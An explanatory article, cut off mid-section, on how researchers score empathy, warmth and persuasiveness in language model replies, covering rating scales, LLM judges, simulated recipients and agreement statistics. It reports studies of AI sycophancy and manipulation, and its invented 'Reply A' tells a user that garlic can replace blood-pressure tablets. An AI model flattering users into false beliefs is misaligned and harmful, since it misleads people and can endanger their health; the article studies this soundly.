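# Measuring empathy and persuasiveness in language model replies: how reliable the scores are and what they reward

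## Deciding what is to be measured

Language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People consult them about illness, grief, quarrels and politics, and researchers now score how empathic, warm or persuasive the replies are. A person or a second language model may rate each reply on a scale, or researchers may instead check whether the person who received the reply changed their mind.

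Many developers now train a model's character, meaning how it responds as well as what information it gives, so they have a use for these scores. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", that Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users, and that the companion services Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance. Health and psychology researchers use the scores to compare models with people. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters read answers to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Answers by humans with a psychology background averaged 3.71 for empathy, and answers by three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. In an earlier estimate pooled from 19 effect sizes,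 models also scored higher than people, by about half a standard deviation.

Persuasion scores also matter to regulators. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) points out that under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation, among other risks. Google DeepMind published results on manipulation with its Gemini 3 model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind them.

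Researchers cannot measure the empathy or persuasiveness of a reply directly, as they can a person's height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to language model testing. Researchers have to define a construct before they can develop a scale for it.

### Empathic communication, warmth and tone

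Empathic communication is wording that acknowledges a person's feelings and situation so that they feel understood. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) consider how a message may make someone feel. They deliberately leave out empathy as a trait, the capacity to understand what another person feels, because applying that idea to a language model leads to a dispute about what the words mean. They also leave it out because a transcript does not show intentions. Their expert raters agreed fairly well on whether a supporter had asked questions or given advice, but much less well on items that required guessing the supporter's intentions or the listener's state of mind.

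In people, too, how empathic someone feels can differ from how empathic their words are. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 participants to comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble. How empathic the participants said they were in general explained at most 0.4% of the variation in how well they communicated empathy. *Are You Really Empathic?* (2025) found a stronger link when people told a personal story to a listener and then rated that listener. They rated listeners with high trait empathy as much more empathic, although the empathy that listeners reported feeling at the time made no reliable difference. The results may conflict because the first study used a language model to score typed messages, while the second asked the storytellers, who presumably had more than words to go on, unlike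 someone reading a chatbot's typed reply.

Users seem to make the same distinction. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and one explicitly separated displaying empathy from having it. So a reader can give a reply a high score without believing that the model feels anything. What the score measures is usually called perceived empathy, meaning the reader's judgment of how understood or cared for a message made, or would make, its recipient feel. Human raters are often outsiders who read the exchange afterwards and guess how the recipient felt or would feel.

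Warmth is the degree to which a reply leads readers to infer friendly intent, trustworthiness and sociability. Ibrahim and colleagues take the idea from the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory in which warmth covers judgements about whether others mean to help or to harm. They list expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", an informal register and validating language as signs of warmth in wording. Warmth therefore overlaps with empathic communication but is broader. For example, an answer about train times can be warm even though the user has no trouble that calls for empathy.

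Tone is the manner of a reply as distinct from its content, and it includes warmth, formality and bluntness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tried to change tone alone, and they print their instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the same study. One set told a model to rewrite replies as if the user's closest friend were speaking, while keeping every factual detail. Another told it to remove reassurance, exclamation marks and every "we". Models trained on the warm rewrites went on to make more factual errors, so tone and content are not as cleanly separable as the instructions imply.

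### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasiveness is the capacity of a message or conversation to change what someone believes, intends or does. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) count influence as persuasion only if it works through a person's own decision-making and the person could in principle resist it, which rules out coercion. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which openly engages reasoning with arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in reasoning. Deception is manipulation that works through a false belief.

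Definitions of lying and manipulation among people usually depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) avoids this problem by defining manipulative output without mentioning a mind. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. As with empathy, researchers then study the message instead of the writer. Jones and Bergen see a drawback in dropping intent entirely, because it becomes harder to tell a random falsehood from the output of a system that misleads selectively, when instructions or rewards favour it. They prefer to use the system's behaviour and training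 to tell the two apart.

Even with the definitions settled, some messages are hard to classify. A message that uses only true but carefully chosen facts could count as either honest argument or manipulation. Measuring a change of mind doesn't show which of the two caused it. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest argument and manipulative cues may both have contributed to it.

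### An invented case: garlic and blood pressure

In an invented case, a frightened user writes that their father has high blood pressure, hates his tablets, and can skip them because garlic works. Here are three possible replies.

- Reply A, warm and agreeing: "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening, and it's plain how much you love him. You're right that garlic works, so he can leave the tablets and you can both breathe a little easier."
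- Reply B, warm and correcting: "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening, and it's plain how much you love him. Garlic can't replace his tablets, though, and stopping them could be dangerous. Please ask him to keep taking them and to tell his doctor what he hates about them."
- Reply C, curt and correcting: "No. Garlic does not replace blood pressure tablets. He should keep taking them and talk to his doctor."

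A comparison of replies A and B is mostly about agreement, because both open with the same sentence, while B and C give the same advice and differ mostly in tone.

Reply A is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. It also arguably meets the mind-free definition of manipulation, because it reinforces a belief by misrepresenting the facts, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Reply B accepts the user's fear but rejects the belief. A coarse measure can miss this difference between the two replies. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic instructions. Both versions validated the user in 94.3% of replies, but the strong version accepted the user's framing of the situation in 71.6% of replies and the mild version in 58.8%. People also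 missed sycophancy of this kind in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), where lay raters looked for places where an emotional-support reply endorsed the user's view. By majority vote, they found only 60% of the instances that two trained annotators had both marked.

### Text, impression and effect

A score can describe features of the text, the impression the text makes on a reader, or its effect on the recipient. The garlic replies can rank differently on each of these measures. The rankings below are guesses about an invented case.

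| What the score describes | Question behind the score | Likely order |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Does the reply acknowledge the user's fear? | A and B level, C last |
| Text | Is the medical claim correct? | B and C level, A last |
| Impression | How cared for would the user feel? | A or B first, C last |
| Effect | Is the user calmer this evening? | A probably first |
| Effect | Does the user now think the tablets are necessary? | B or C first, A last |

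Text features are properties of a reply that an annotator or a program can identify without asking how anyone feels about it. They are comparatively easy to check, but someone has to choose which ones to count, and that choice can determine in advance which replies score highest.

Impressions are harder to predict. Reply A tells the user what they hope to hear, but that may not make it seem warmer than Reply B. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read replies to personal and workplace conflicts, written at five levels from critical to extremely flattering. Perceived warmth mostly rose until the reply was supportive but still balanced, which is roughly where Reply B sits, and then fell as the flattery increased. But for conflicts in personal relationships, warmth rose again at the most flattering level, so a worried son or daughter might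 find either reply warmer.

An impression also depends partly on the person who has it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), differences between raters accounted for 32.20% of the variation in ratings of emotional empathy, and differences between texts for 18.81%. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had chosen to talk to an AI and got one rated its empathy more highly than people who had chosen a human but got an AI. The researchers then scored the AI's messages with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare replies in place of a human rater, and found no significant difference in the empathy of the wording. If the judge was right, something other than the empathy of the wording caused the difference in ratings.

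Effects are changes in what the recipient believes, feels or does afterwards, and a study has to specify which change it measures and when. As the table suggests, A and B may rank in opposite orders depending on whether the study measures relief that evening or tablets taken over a week. It is unclear whether B or C would do better, since B's kindness might keep the user listening, but C's bluntness might leave less room for doubt.

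These separations appear in data as well as in made-up families. Naveed and Fain also tested a version of their model that put accuracy first. Under repeated pressure to accept wrong answers, it finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, against 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Participants in one study each discussed policy questions with one version, and they rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness and the sycophantic one 4.47. The ranking on text was thus the reverse of the ranking on impression. In a second study, which measured effect, participants revised emails with feedback from the same versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably. The instructions changed agreement and manner together, so the accurate version's lower respectfulness rating may have been due to bluntness (Reply C's fault) rather than disagreement, which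 Reply B shares. The accuracy test and the ratings also came from different tasks.

Within a single experiment, the replies that make a better impression can have a worse effect. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) consulted a model about an interpersonal conflict. They rated the sycophantic version higher for quality and trust, but it left them 28% less willing to repair the conflict in a study with a hypothetical chat and 10% less willing in one with a live chat.

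For persuasion, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, across nine studies with 10,101 participants. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. The difference matters legally because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm to measure it, so they count cues and measure small, safe shifts in belief and behaviour, neither of which is the harm the law describes.

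Some measures are hard to classify as effects or impressions. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) first analysed the empathic language in replies to people facing verbal harassment, then asked 431 new participants to read a harassment scenario and a reply and to rate how heard they felt and how able to cope. Because these participants were reading about a scenario, their coping scores are closer to impressions of what would help than to effects.

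### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result across raters, items or repeated runs. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes the broader idea of construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to.

A scale can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher scored empathy by counting the words in a reply. Two careful people would always get the same count, whenever they counted, so the reliability would be close to perfect. But a long lecture on sodium would score higher than a short letter of condolence, because the scale measures only length.

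Different sorts of error harm reliability and validity, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out for language models used as judges. Random error, such as a tired rater clicking 3 instead of 4, makes scores less reliable, and averaging over more raters reduces it. Systematic error harms validity. If everyone on a panel likes long replies, adding raters who share that preference only makes the wrong score more precise.

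Length in that example is a confound, a feature other than the quality being measured that affects the score. The garlic replies have the same confound, because Reply C is both shorter and curter than Reply B. If raters rank C last for empathy, its length may be part of the reason. To attribute the ranking to tone, a researcher would need an equally curt version of C that is as long as B.

Constructs such as empathy cannot be measured directly, so researchers look for indirect signs that a measure is valid. Two measures of empathy should correlate with each other more strongly than either does with a measure of something else, such as word count. Persuasiveness has no gold standard against which to check a new method. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore conclude that several methods may rank models alike and still all be tracking something other than persuasion, but if they consistently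 rank models differently, at least one must be measuring something the others are not.

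## Turning empathy and warmth into a number

### A single question

The simplest way to score a reply is to ask people how empathic it is. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, each rater read a post from someone seeking support, then one reply, and rated the reply's appropriateness and empathy on a five-point scale. The researchers recruited 500 people to rate 593 replies, with at least four raters for each. They fitted a statistical model that accounted for some raters being more generous than others, and for some replies being unusually good or bad for their writer. The three language models' higher averages come from this procedure.

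A question like this takes seconds to answer and needs no training, but it leaves each rater to decide what empathy is. One rater may give a high mark for an apology and another for useful advice or the apparent effort behind a long reply, and the average doesn't show which of these earned the marks. The researchers used the ratings only to check "face validity", meaning whether the replies look empathic. Many studies that compare chatbots with doctors rely more heavily on similar questions, which nobody has validated.

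A single question may also fail to separate good replies from each other. The three language models scored within 0.06 points of one another. They may have written equally well, since all three had the same instruction to write "an appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words. But a rater who has already given one reply a 4 has little room to score a better one higher.

### Scales with several items

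A longer scale divides a quality such as empathy into parts, and raters judge each part. Kumar and colleagues print the questions from four such scales in their 2025 study of LLM judges. The table paraphrases those questions.

| Scale | Marks | What raters judge |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues (2018) | 1 to 5 | Whether the reply shows understanding of the person's feelings; whether it is appropriate and on topic; whether it is easy to understand |
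| EPITOME (2020) | 0 to 2 | Emotional reactions: does it express warmth, compassion or concern? Explorations: does it try to explore the person's experiences and feelings? Interpretations: does it communicate an understanding of them? |
| Perceived Empathy (2024) | 1 to 7 | How far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; how much emotional support it gives; how much practical advice it gives; how much effort the writer made |
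| Lend an Ear (2025) | 1 to 5 | Merits: validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, paraphrasing to show understanding. Faults: unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions |

Only one of the three Empathetic Dialogues questions is about empathy. Reply C in the garlic example, the curt correction, would score well on the other two without acknowledging any feeling.

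Raters using EPITOME check whether a reply expresses concern, shows that the writer has understood the person's experience, and asks about that experience, which is called exploration. They mark each as absent, weak or strong, and a reply has to do all three to get full marks. The items draw on a scheme for coding motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts judged the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" to be a weak exploration because it was superficial and pushed the effort back onto the person in trouble. A moving letter of condolence that contains no question would get nothing for exploration.

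For the first six Perceived Empathy items, raters instead have to predict how the reply would make someone feel. The nine items overlap heavily. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one item that the other items together predict. A factor of 10 means that the others predict 90% of it. Eight of the nine Perceived Empathy items exceeded 10, as did all three Empathetic Dialogues items. A researcher who reports nine separate scores may be reporting much the same judgement several times. The effort item has another problem when a language model wrote the reply, because raters can only guess at effort from the text, and length is an obvious clue.

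Lend an Ear is the only one of the four with items for faults. Kumar and colleagues based it partly on research on listening and doctor-patient communication. Their experts marked "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissing emotions because it treated one person's trouble as something everyone has. A scale with no items for faults would give that reply no credit but wouldn't mark it down.

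Stewart Mercer and colleagues published the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure in 2004 for patients to fill in after a medical consultation. Patients rate ten items from poor to excellent. Several are about the relationship, such as whether the doctor put the patient at ease, listened properly and showed compassion. Others are about practical tasks, such as explaining things clearly, helping the patient take control and making a plan together. A doctor can therefore raise a CARE score with a good explanation, which would not raise an EPITOME score. A researcher who applies CARE to a single chatbot reply usually has no patient to ask, and some items barely fit, such as whether the doctor let the patient tell their story.

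Some items on these scales describe behaviours that a rater can almost count. For example, a rater can judge whether a reply encourages elaboration by looking for questions about the person's experience. Raters agree more readily on such items, but a developer could raise the score by making a model end every reply with a question. Scores based on a rater's impression are harder to raise this way, because a rater who finds the question tiresome can mark the reply down. However, impressions also depend on everything else that affects a reader's feelings, including whether the reply agrees with them. Items such as paraphrasing fall in between, because raters can see a paraphrase but still have to decide whether it shows understanding or just repeats the user's words.

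### The garlic replies on two scales

The choice of items can change which reply scores highest. The marks below are guesses at how a rater might score the three replies to the user who believes garlic can replace their father's blood pressure tablets. Adding the item scores is the simplest way to get a total, though researchers may prefer to report them separately.

| Perceived Empathy (1 to 7) | A: warm, agreeing | B: warm, correcting | C: curt, correcting |
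|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Validated | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Affirmed | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Accepted | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Cared for | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Seen | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Emotional support | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Practical advice | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Effort | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Total out of 63** | **46** | **48** | **17** |

For Lend an Ear, the table reverses the marks for the three faults, so that 5 means the fault is absent.

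| Lend an Ear (1 to 5) | A: warm, agreeing | B: warm, correcting | C: curt, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| No unsolicited advice | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| No shift of focus to oneself | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No dismissal of emotions | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total out of 30** | **22** | **20** | **12** |

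Reply B scores higher on Perceived Empathy and Reply A scores higher on Lend an Ear, mostly because B's advice to keep taking the tablets raises its score on the first scale and lowers it on the second. If a researcher dropped practical advice and effort from Perceived Empathy, reasonably, since neither is a feeling, A would score higher there too, by 40 to 36.

Neither scale has an item for whether the advice is right. Lend an Ear counts unsolicited advice as a fault because people in distress often want someone to listen first. That rule is sensible for a quarrel with a sister but not for someone about to stop necessary medicine. If B ended by asking what worried the user most, its mark for elaboration might rise from 1 to 4, and it would then beat A on Lend an Ear by 23 to 22 with the same medical content.

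### Computing warmth from word probabilities

A program can score warmth without any raters. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) introduces measures based on the idea that some texts sound like a friend talking and others like a stranger. The measures use GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, to estimate how probable a text is. HumT, which measures human-like tone, compares a text's probability after "He said" or "She said" with its probability after "It said". SocioT applies the same method to warmth, social closeness, status and gender.

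To measure warmth, the program goes through these steps.

1. It puts a warm introduction in front of the text: "The friend said", "The lover said", "The mentor said" or "The idol said". GPT-2 estimates the probability of each combination, and the program adds the four probabilities together.
2. It does the same with four cold introductions, in which the speaker is a stranger, an enemy, an examiner or a dictator.
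3. It divides the warm total by the cold total and takes the logarithm.

The formula is

$$T_D(s)=\log\frac{P_{D^+}(s)}{P_{D^-}(s)},\qquad P_{D^+}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{w\in D^+}P\big(w+s[:300]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the text, $D$ is the quality (warmth, in this case), $D^+$ is the set of warm introductions and $D^-$ the set of cold ones. The expression $w+s[:300]$ means an introduction followed by the first 300 characters of the text. The program calculates $P_{D^-}$ in the same way from the cold set. It repeats each calculation $n=100$ times and averages the results to reduce noise.

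The probabilities in this example are invented. Each row uses its own very small unit, which cancels out in the division.

| Text | Friend, lover, mentor, idol | Stranger, enemy, examiner, dictator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening." | 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 | log(12/4) = 1.10 |
| "Garlic does not replace blood pressure tablets." | 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 4 | 1.5 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 5 | log(4/5) = −0.22 |

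The first sentence is three times as probable after a warm introduction as after a cold one, and the second is slightly less probable after the warm one. A long text, or one full of rare words, is improbable whoever is speaking. Dividing one probability by the other cancels most of that effect, because both are probabilities of the same words.

The difference between two texts' scores on the same measure is easier to interpret than the sign of one score, because a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a text is neutral. The probability of an introduction and a text together depends partly on how common the introduction is, so "The friend said" would have an advantage over "The examiner said" even if the text suited both equally. The measure of social closeness also compares six close introductions, such as "My wife said", with only one distant one, "The stranger said", and the formula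 adds them up instead of averaging them.

Cheng and colleagues also used LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories, to compare the highest-scoring quarter of texts with the lowest. Texts that scored as warm had a more positive tone and more personal pronouns, especially "you". Texts that scored as cold had more articles, long words, long sentences and analytical language. An explanation of why someone should not stop taking a medicine will probably contain more of the cold features, even if the writer means it kindly. The 300-character limit adds to this problem, because a 100-word reply usually runs well past it. A model could open with two friendly sentences, follow them with a page of brusque instructions, and get the same score as a model that stayed friendly throughout.

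To validate the measures, four students who knew the project labelled 60 model outputs and 60 web texts for each quality. For warmth, they judged whether each text seemed to come from a warm speaker. Texts that most of them labelled warm had higher average scores, and the sign of the score tended to match the label. Because the labels were yes-or-no, the check supports using the measure to sort warm texts from cold ones more than it supports treating a score of 0.8 as warmer than 0.7.

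Even a valid warmth score would not show which reply people want. Cheng and colleagues examined five datasets of preferences between replies, four recording people's choices and one recording a language model's. The preferred replies were on average less human-like and less warm, but the differences were small. In one dataset, the two groups of replies had average human-likeness scores of 0.04 and 0.08, so the ratio of probabilities differed by about 4%. Most of the data came from general use, and Cheng and colleagues note that people seeking emotional support may prefer more empathetic language.

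### Language models as judges

GPT-2 only supplies probabilities, whereas an LLM judge applies a list of criteria. EQ-Bench, a public ranking of language models by emotional intelligence, didn't use a judge at first. Its first version (Paech, 2023) had 60 questions, in which models read a dialogue and predicted how intensely the characters felt various emotions. The scores were highly repeatable, but they correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning that covers subjects such as law and chemistry. Paech suggested that both tests might capture similar aspects of general intelligence.

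The third version of EQ-Bench tests what models write. In some tasks, they role-play scenes such as a parenting dispute or tension at work over several turns, and have to set out what they and others think and feel before replying. In others, they analyse a transcript. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the judge in the May 2025 version. EQ-Bench lists eight criteria for the ranking, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene". Reply B could beat Reply A on that last criterion if the judge knows enough about blood pressure. The judge also scores warmth and traits such as compliance and moralising separately from 0 to 10, but these scores don't count towards the ranking.

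The judge can either give each transcript an absolute score on the criteria or compare two models' transcripts of the same scene and decide which is better on each criterion, and by how much. According to the EQ-Bench documentation, comparisons separate models much better, especially near the top. They cost roughly $10 to $20 per model, against $1.50 for one round of absolute scoring. The program cuts transcripts to a similar length before a comparison so that length doesn't bias the result, but it usually leaves them whole for absolute scoring.

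A ranking method then turns the wins and losses into scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, which EQ-Bench uses for its public table, every competitor $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

A competitor whose strength is 1 higher should win about 73% of the time. Elo scores, familiar from chess, express the same idea on a different scale. In a sample run in the documentation, Mistral Medium 3 scored 1273 and Mistral Large scored 1127. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Mistral Medium 3 should win about 70% of comparisons between the two. Mistral Medium 3 was also the judge in that run, so it was judging its own replies.

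Unlike absolute ratings, pairwise scores show only which of two replies is better, so the top model in a poor group gets a high score however bad its replies are. A developer deciding whether a model is good enough to talk to bereaved people also needs some absolute standard.

EQ-Bench's documentation warns that a single judge may be biased, and it claims to measure performance only "under a consistent LLM judge". Kumar and colleagues compared a language model's judgements with people's in their 2026 experiment on practising empathy with a chatbot. The model scored 150 conversations on six components of empathic communication and, separately, chose between conversations in pairs. Independent human raters then chose between pairs too. The human ranking correlated at 0.75 with the model's absolute scores and at 0.85 with the ranking from its pairwise choices. The wider the gap in the model's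 scores, the more often people chose the conversation it had scored higher. The model's pairwise ranking may have matched the human ranking more closely partly because the people were also choosing between pairs.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and language models in emotional support dialogues, found that leading models agreed with human evaluators in about 78.7% of thousands of pairwise comparisons, where random choice would give about 50%. Its analysis suggests that models achieve this agreement partly through stylistic warmth and fluency, while people vary their strategies more and infer more from context. So the agreement may be weakest when a plainly worded reply fits the situation unusually well.

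*HEART*'s replies can differ in many ways. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) introduces a narrower test for automatic judges, the Empathy Preference Benchmark. It contains about 1,000 pairs of replies, like Reply B and Reply C. Both replies in a pair answer the same question with comparable practical content, but one is designed to be more empathetic. People rate the replies, and a judge passes if its scores rank the two in the same order as the median human ratings. Matching the content removes one confound, but before people rate a pair, the researchers also check automatically that the empathetic reply gives the stronger signal of empathy. This check probably removes the closest pairs, on which judges would be most likely to fail.

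### Simulated and real recipients

All these judges read a conversation from outside. A benchmark can instead use a simulated recipient, a language model that plays the person in trouble and reports the character's feelings as the conversation goes on. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the character a persona, a background event, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent. Before the conversation begins, a language model also writes rules for how the character will react to different kinds of reply.

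The character starts with a numerical emotion score. After each message from the model under test, the simulator works out how the message would change the character's emotion, updates the score, and writes the character's next message to match the new mood. The tested model's result is the final score, which Zhang and colleagues average over 100 conversations. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first with 79.9 and raised the character's score to the success threshold in 51 conversations. The original GPT-4o scored 31.8.

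A model scores well by satisfying the character's hidden intention. In the garlic case, a character who wants permission to stop arguing with their father would probably feel better after Reply A, while one who wants to protect him might prefer Reply B. Whoever sets the intentions and reaction rules therefore strongly influences which kind of support scores well.

Zhang and colleagues report that the final emotion score correlates at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a helper understands and accepts a client. DeepSeek-V3, which also played the character, completed the questionnaire in place of a client by rating the character's simulated inner thoughts against its statements. The emotion score also correlates at 0.79 with dialogue quality, which DeepSeek-V3 rated too, using criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures show that DeepSeek-V3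 is fairly consistent with itself. When Zhang and colleagues had other models play the character, the rankings of the tested models correlated at 0.84 or more, so the results don't depend heavily on one simulator. But different simulators could share the same errors about what comforts people.

In a small check with real people, four annotators read 100 points in the dialogues and decided whether the character's emotion should go up or down. The simulator's answer matched the majority 90.0% of the time and individual annotators 85.3% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the simulator gets the direction of a change about right, as judged by outside observers, but not that it gets the sizes of the changes right, and these add up to the final score. The annotators also judged 89.5% of the simulated reactions reasonable, but they had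 already read the character's explanation for each one.

*AttuneBench* (2026) collects its data from the people who received the replies. Twelve participants held 200 conversations with language models about their own concerns, then recorded how their mood had changed, which behaviours they had seen in the model and which they would have preferred. They also chose between replies and edited some of them. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out from the conversation what the participant felt and wanted.

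*Introducing AttuneBench* reports that 5 of the 11 models tested ranked replies, on average, in the opposite direction from the participants' own preferences. Mistral Large was the best at predicting which behaviours participants wanted, but it picked the reply they preferred only 51.7% of the time, little better than chance and far below the 78.7% in *HEART*. The tasks and models differ, so the gap could have several causes. One plausible cause is that models have learned what people in general consider empathic, which helps much less in predicting what one particular person wants.

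A model can do well on *AttuneBench* without writing good replies, because most of the benchmark tests recognition. The leaderboard's composite score weights emotion at 24%, evaluation at 49% and a holistic part at 27%, all based on human annotations. A separate language model scores the replies that the tested models write.

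## Choosing raters and testing whether they agree

Researchers can ask the recipients, trained experts, crowdworkers (people hired online for short tasks) or an LLM judge to rate the replies. Recipients know how a message made them feel but may be too polite to say so. Experts know what to look for but are expensive. Crowdworkers cost less and have usually had little training. An LLM judge can rate thousands of replies overnight. There is no true empathy score to check their ratings against, so researchers usually start by testing whether raters agree with each other.

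### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

In a hypothetical example, two experts rate 100 replies for exploration on EPITOME's scale, where 0 means none, 1 means weak and 2 means strong.

| | Expert 2 gives 0 | Expert 2 gives 1 | Expert 2 gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 gives 0 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Expert 1 gives 1 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Expert 1 gives 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

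The experts give the same mark to 64 replies. That sounds respectable, but two people who handed out marks at these rates without reading anything would still agree on about 36. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. The quadratically weighted version also penalises large disagreements more than small ones, by squaring the difference between the marks:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},\qquad E_{ij}=\frac{r_i\,c_j}{n}$$

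Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of replies to which Expert 1 gave mark $i$ and Expert 2 gave mark $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, which is the row total $r_i$ times the column total $c_j$, divided by the number of replies $n$.

In the table, the experts differ by one point on 32 replies, with a penalty of 1 each, and by two points on 4 replies, with a penalty of 4 each, for a total penalty of 32 + 16 = 48. Chance would produce 48 one-point differences and 16 two-point differences, for a total penalty of 48 + 64 = 112. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 48/112, or 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

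Kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from the pooled marks of all raters. It also works when some marks are missing, which helps with crowdworkers because each usually marks only a few replies.

By a common convention, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is "moderate" and anything above that is "substantial". These labels are arbitrary, and a value that is poor for counting question marks might be the best anyone can manage for judging compassion. In their 2025 study of LLM judges, Kumar and colleagues therefore compare each kappa with what experts achieve on the same item.

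### Why raw agreement and F1 scores mislead

Raw agreement is easiest to inflate when most replies are good. Suppose the two experts both give a 2 to 90 replies out of 100 and disagree by one point on the other 10, with each expert stricter on five of them. Their agreement rises from 64% to 90%, but weighted kappa falls to −0.05. Each expert gives a 2 to 95% of replies, so chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The experts may be competent, but the sample contains too few poor replies to show it.

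*ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that give long-term emotional support, found a similar pattern when it compared an LLM judge with human raters on a sample of 30 dialogue examples, for two versions of a Mistral model. For one version, the judge matched the human mark 70% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.57. For the other, it matched 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19. The paper attributes the low kappa to a ceiling effect, meaning that the human raters gave nearly everything high marks, and concludes that the judge still aligns reasonably well with people. Neither the low kappa nor the 86.7% agreement shows whether the judge can recognise a poor reply. Testing that would require a sample with more poor replies.

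An LLM judge's scores can also show a ceiling effect. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a dataset of Japanese medical dialogues, an LLM judge gave some models near-perfect marks. When crowdworkers rated 100 dialogues, their marks correlated moderately or strongly with the judge's for every model except GPT, which did not get perfect marks from the crowdworkers.

One remedy is to ask about presence and severity separately. Raters in *What Users Cannot See* first decided whether a behaviour was present, then rated its severity from 1 to 4, because weighted kappa is unstable for rare behaviours. Separate questions also distinguish raters who miss a behaviour from those who notice it but consider it mild. The lay raters' main error was missing endorsements of the user's view, since they were right 86% of the time when a reply contained none.

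Researchers who test an LLM judge often take the experts' median mark as the correct answer and calculate an F1 score. For a yes-or-no question, F1 is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

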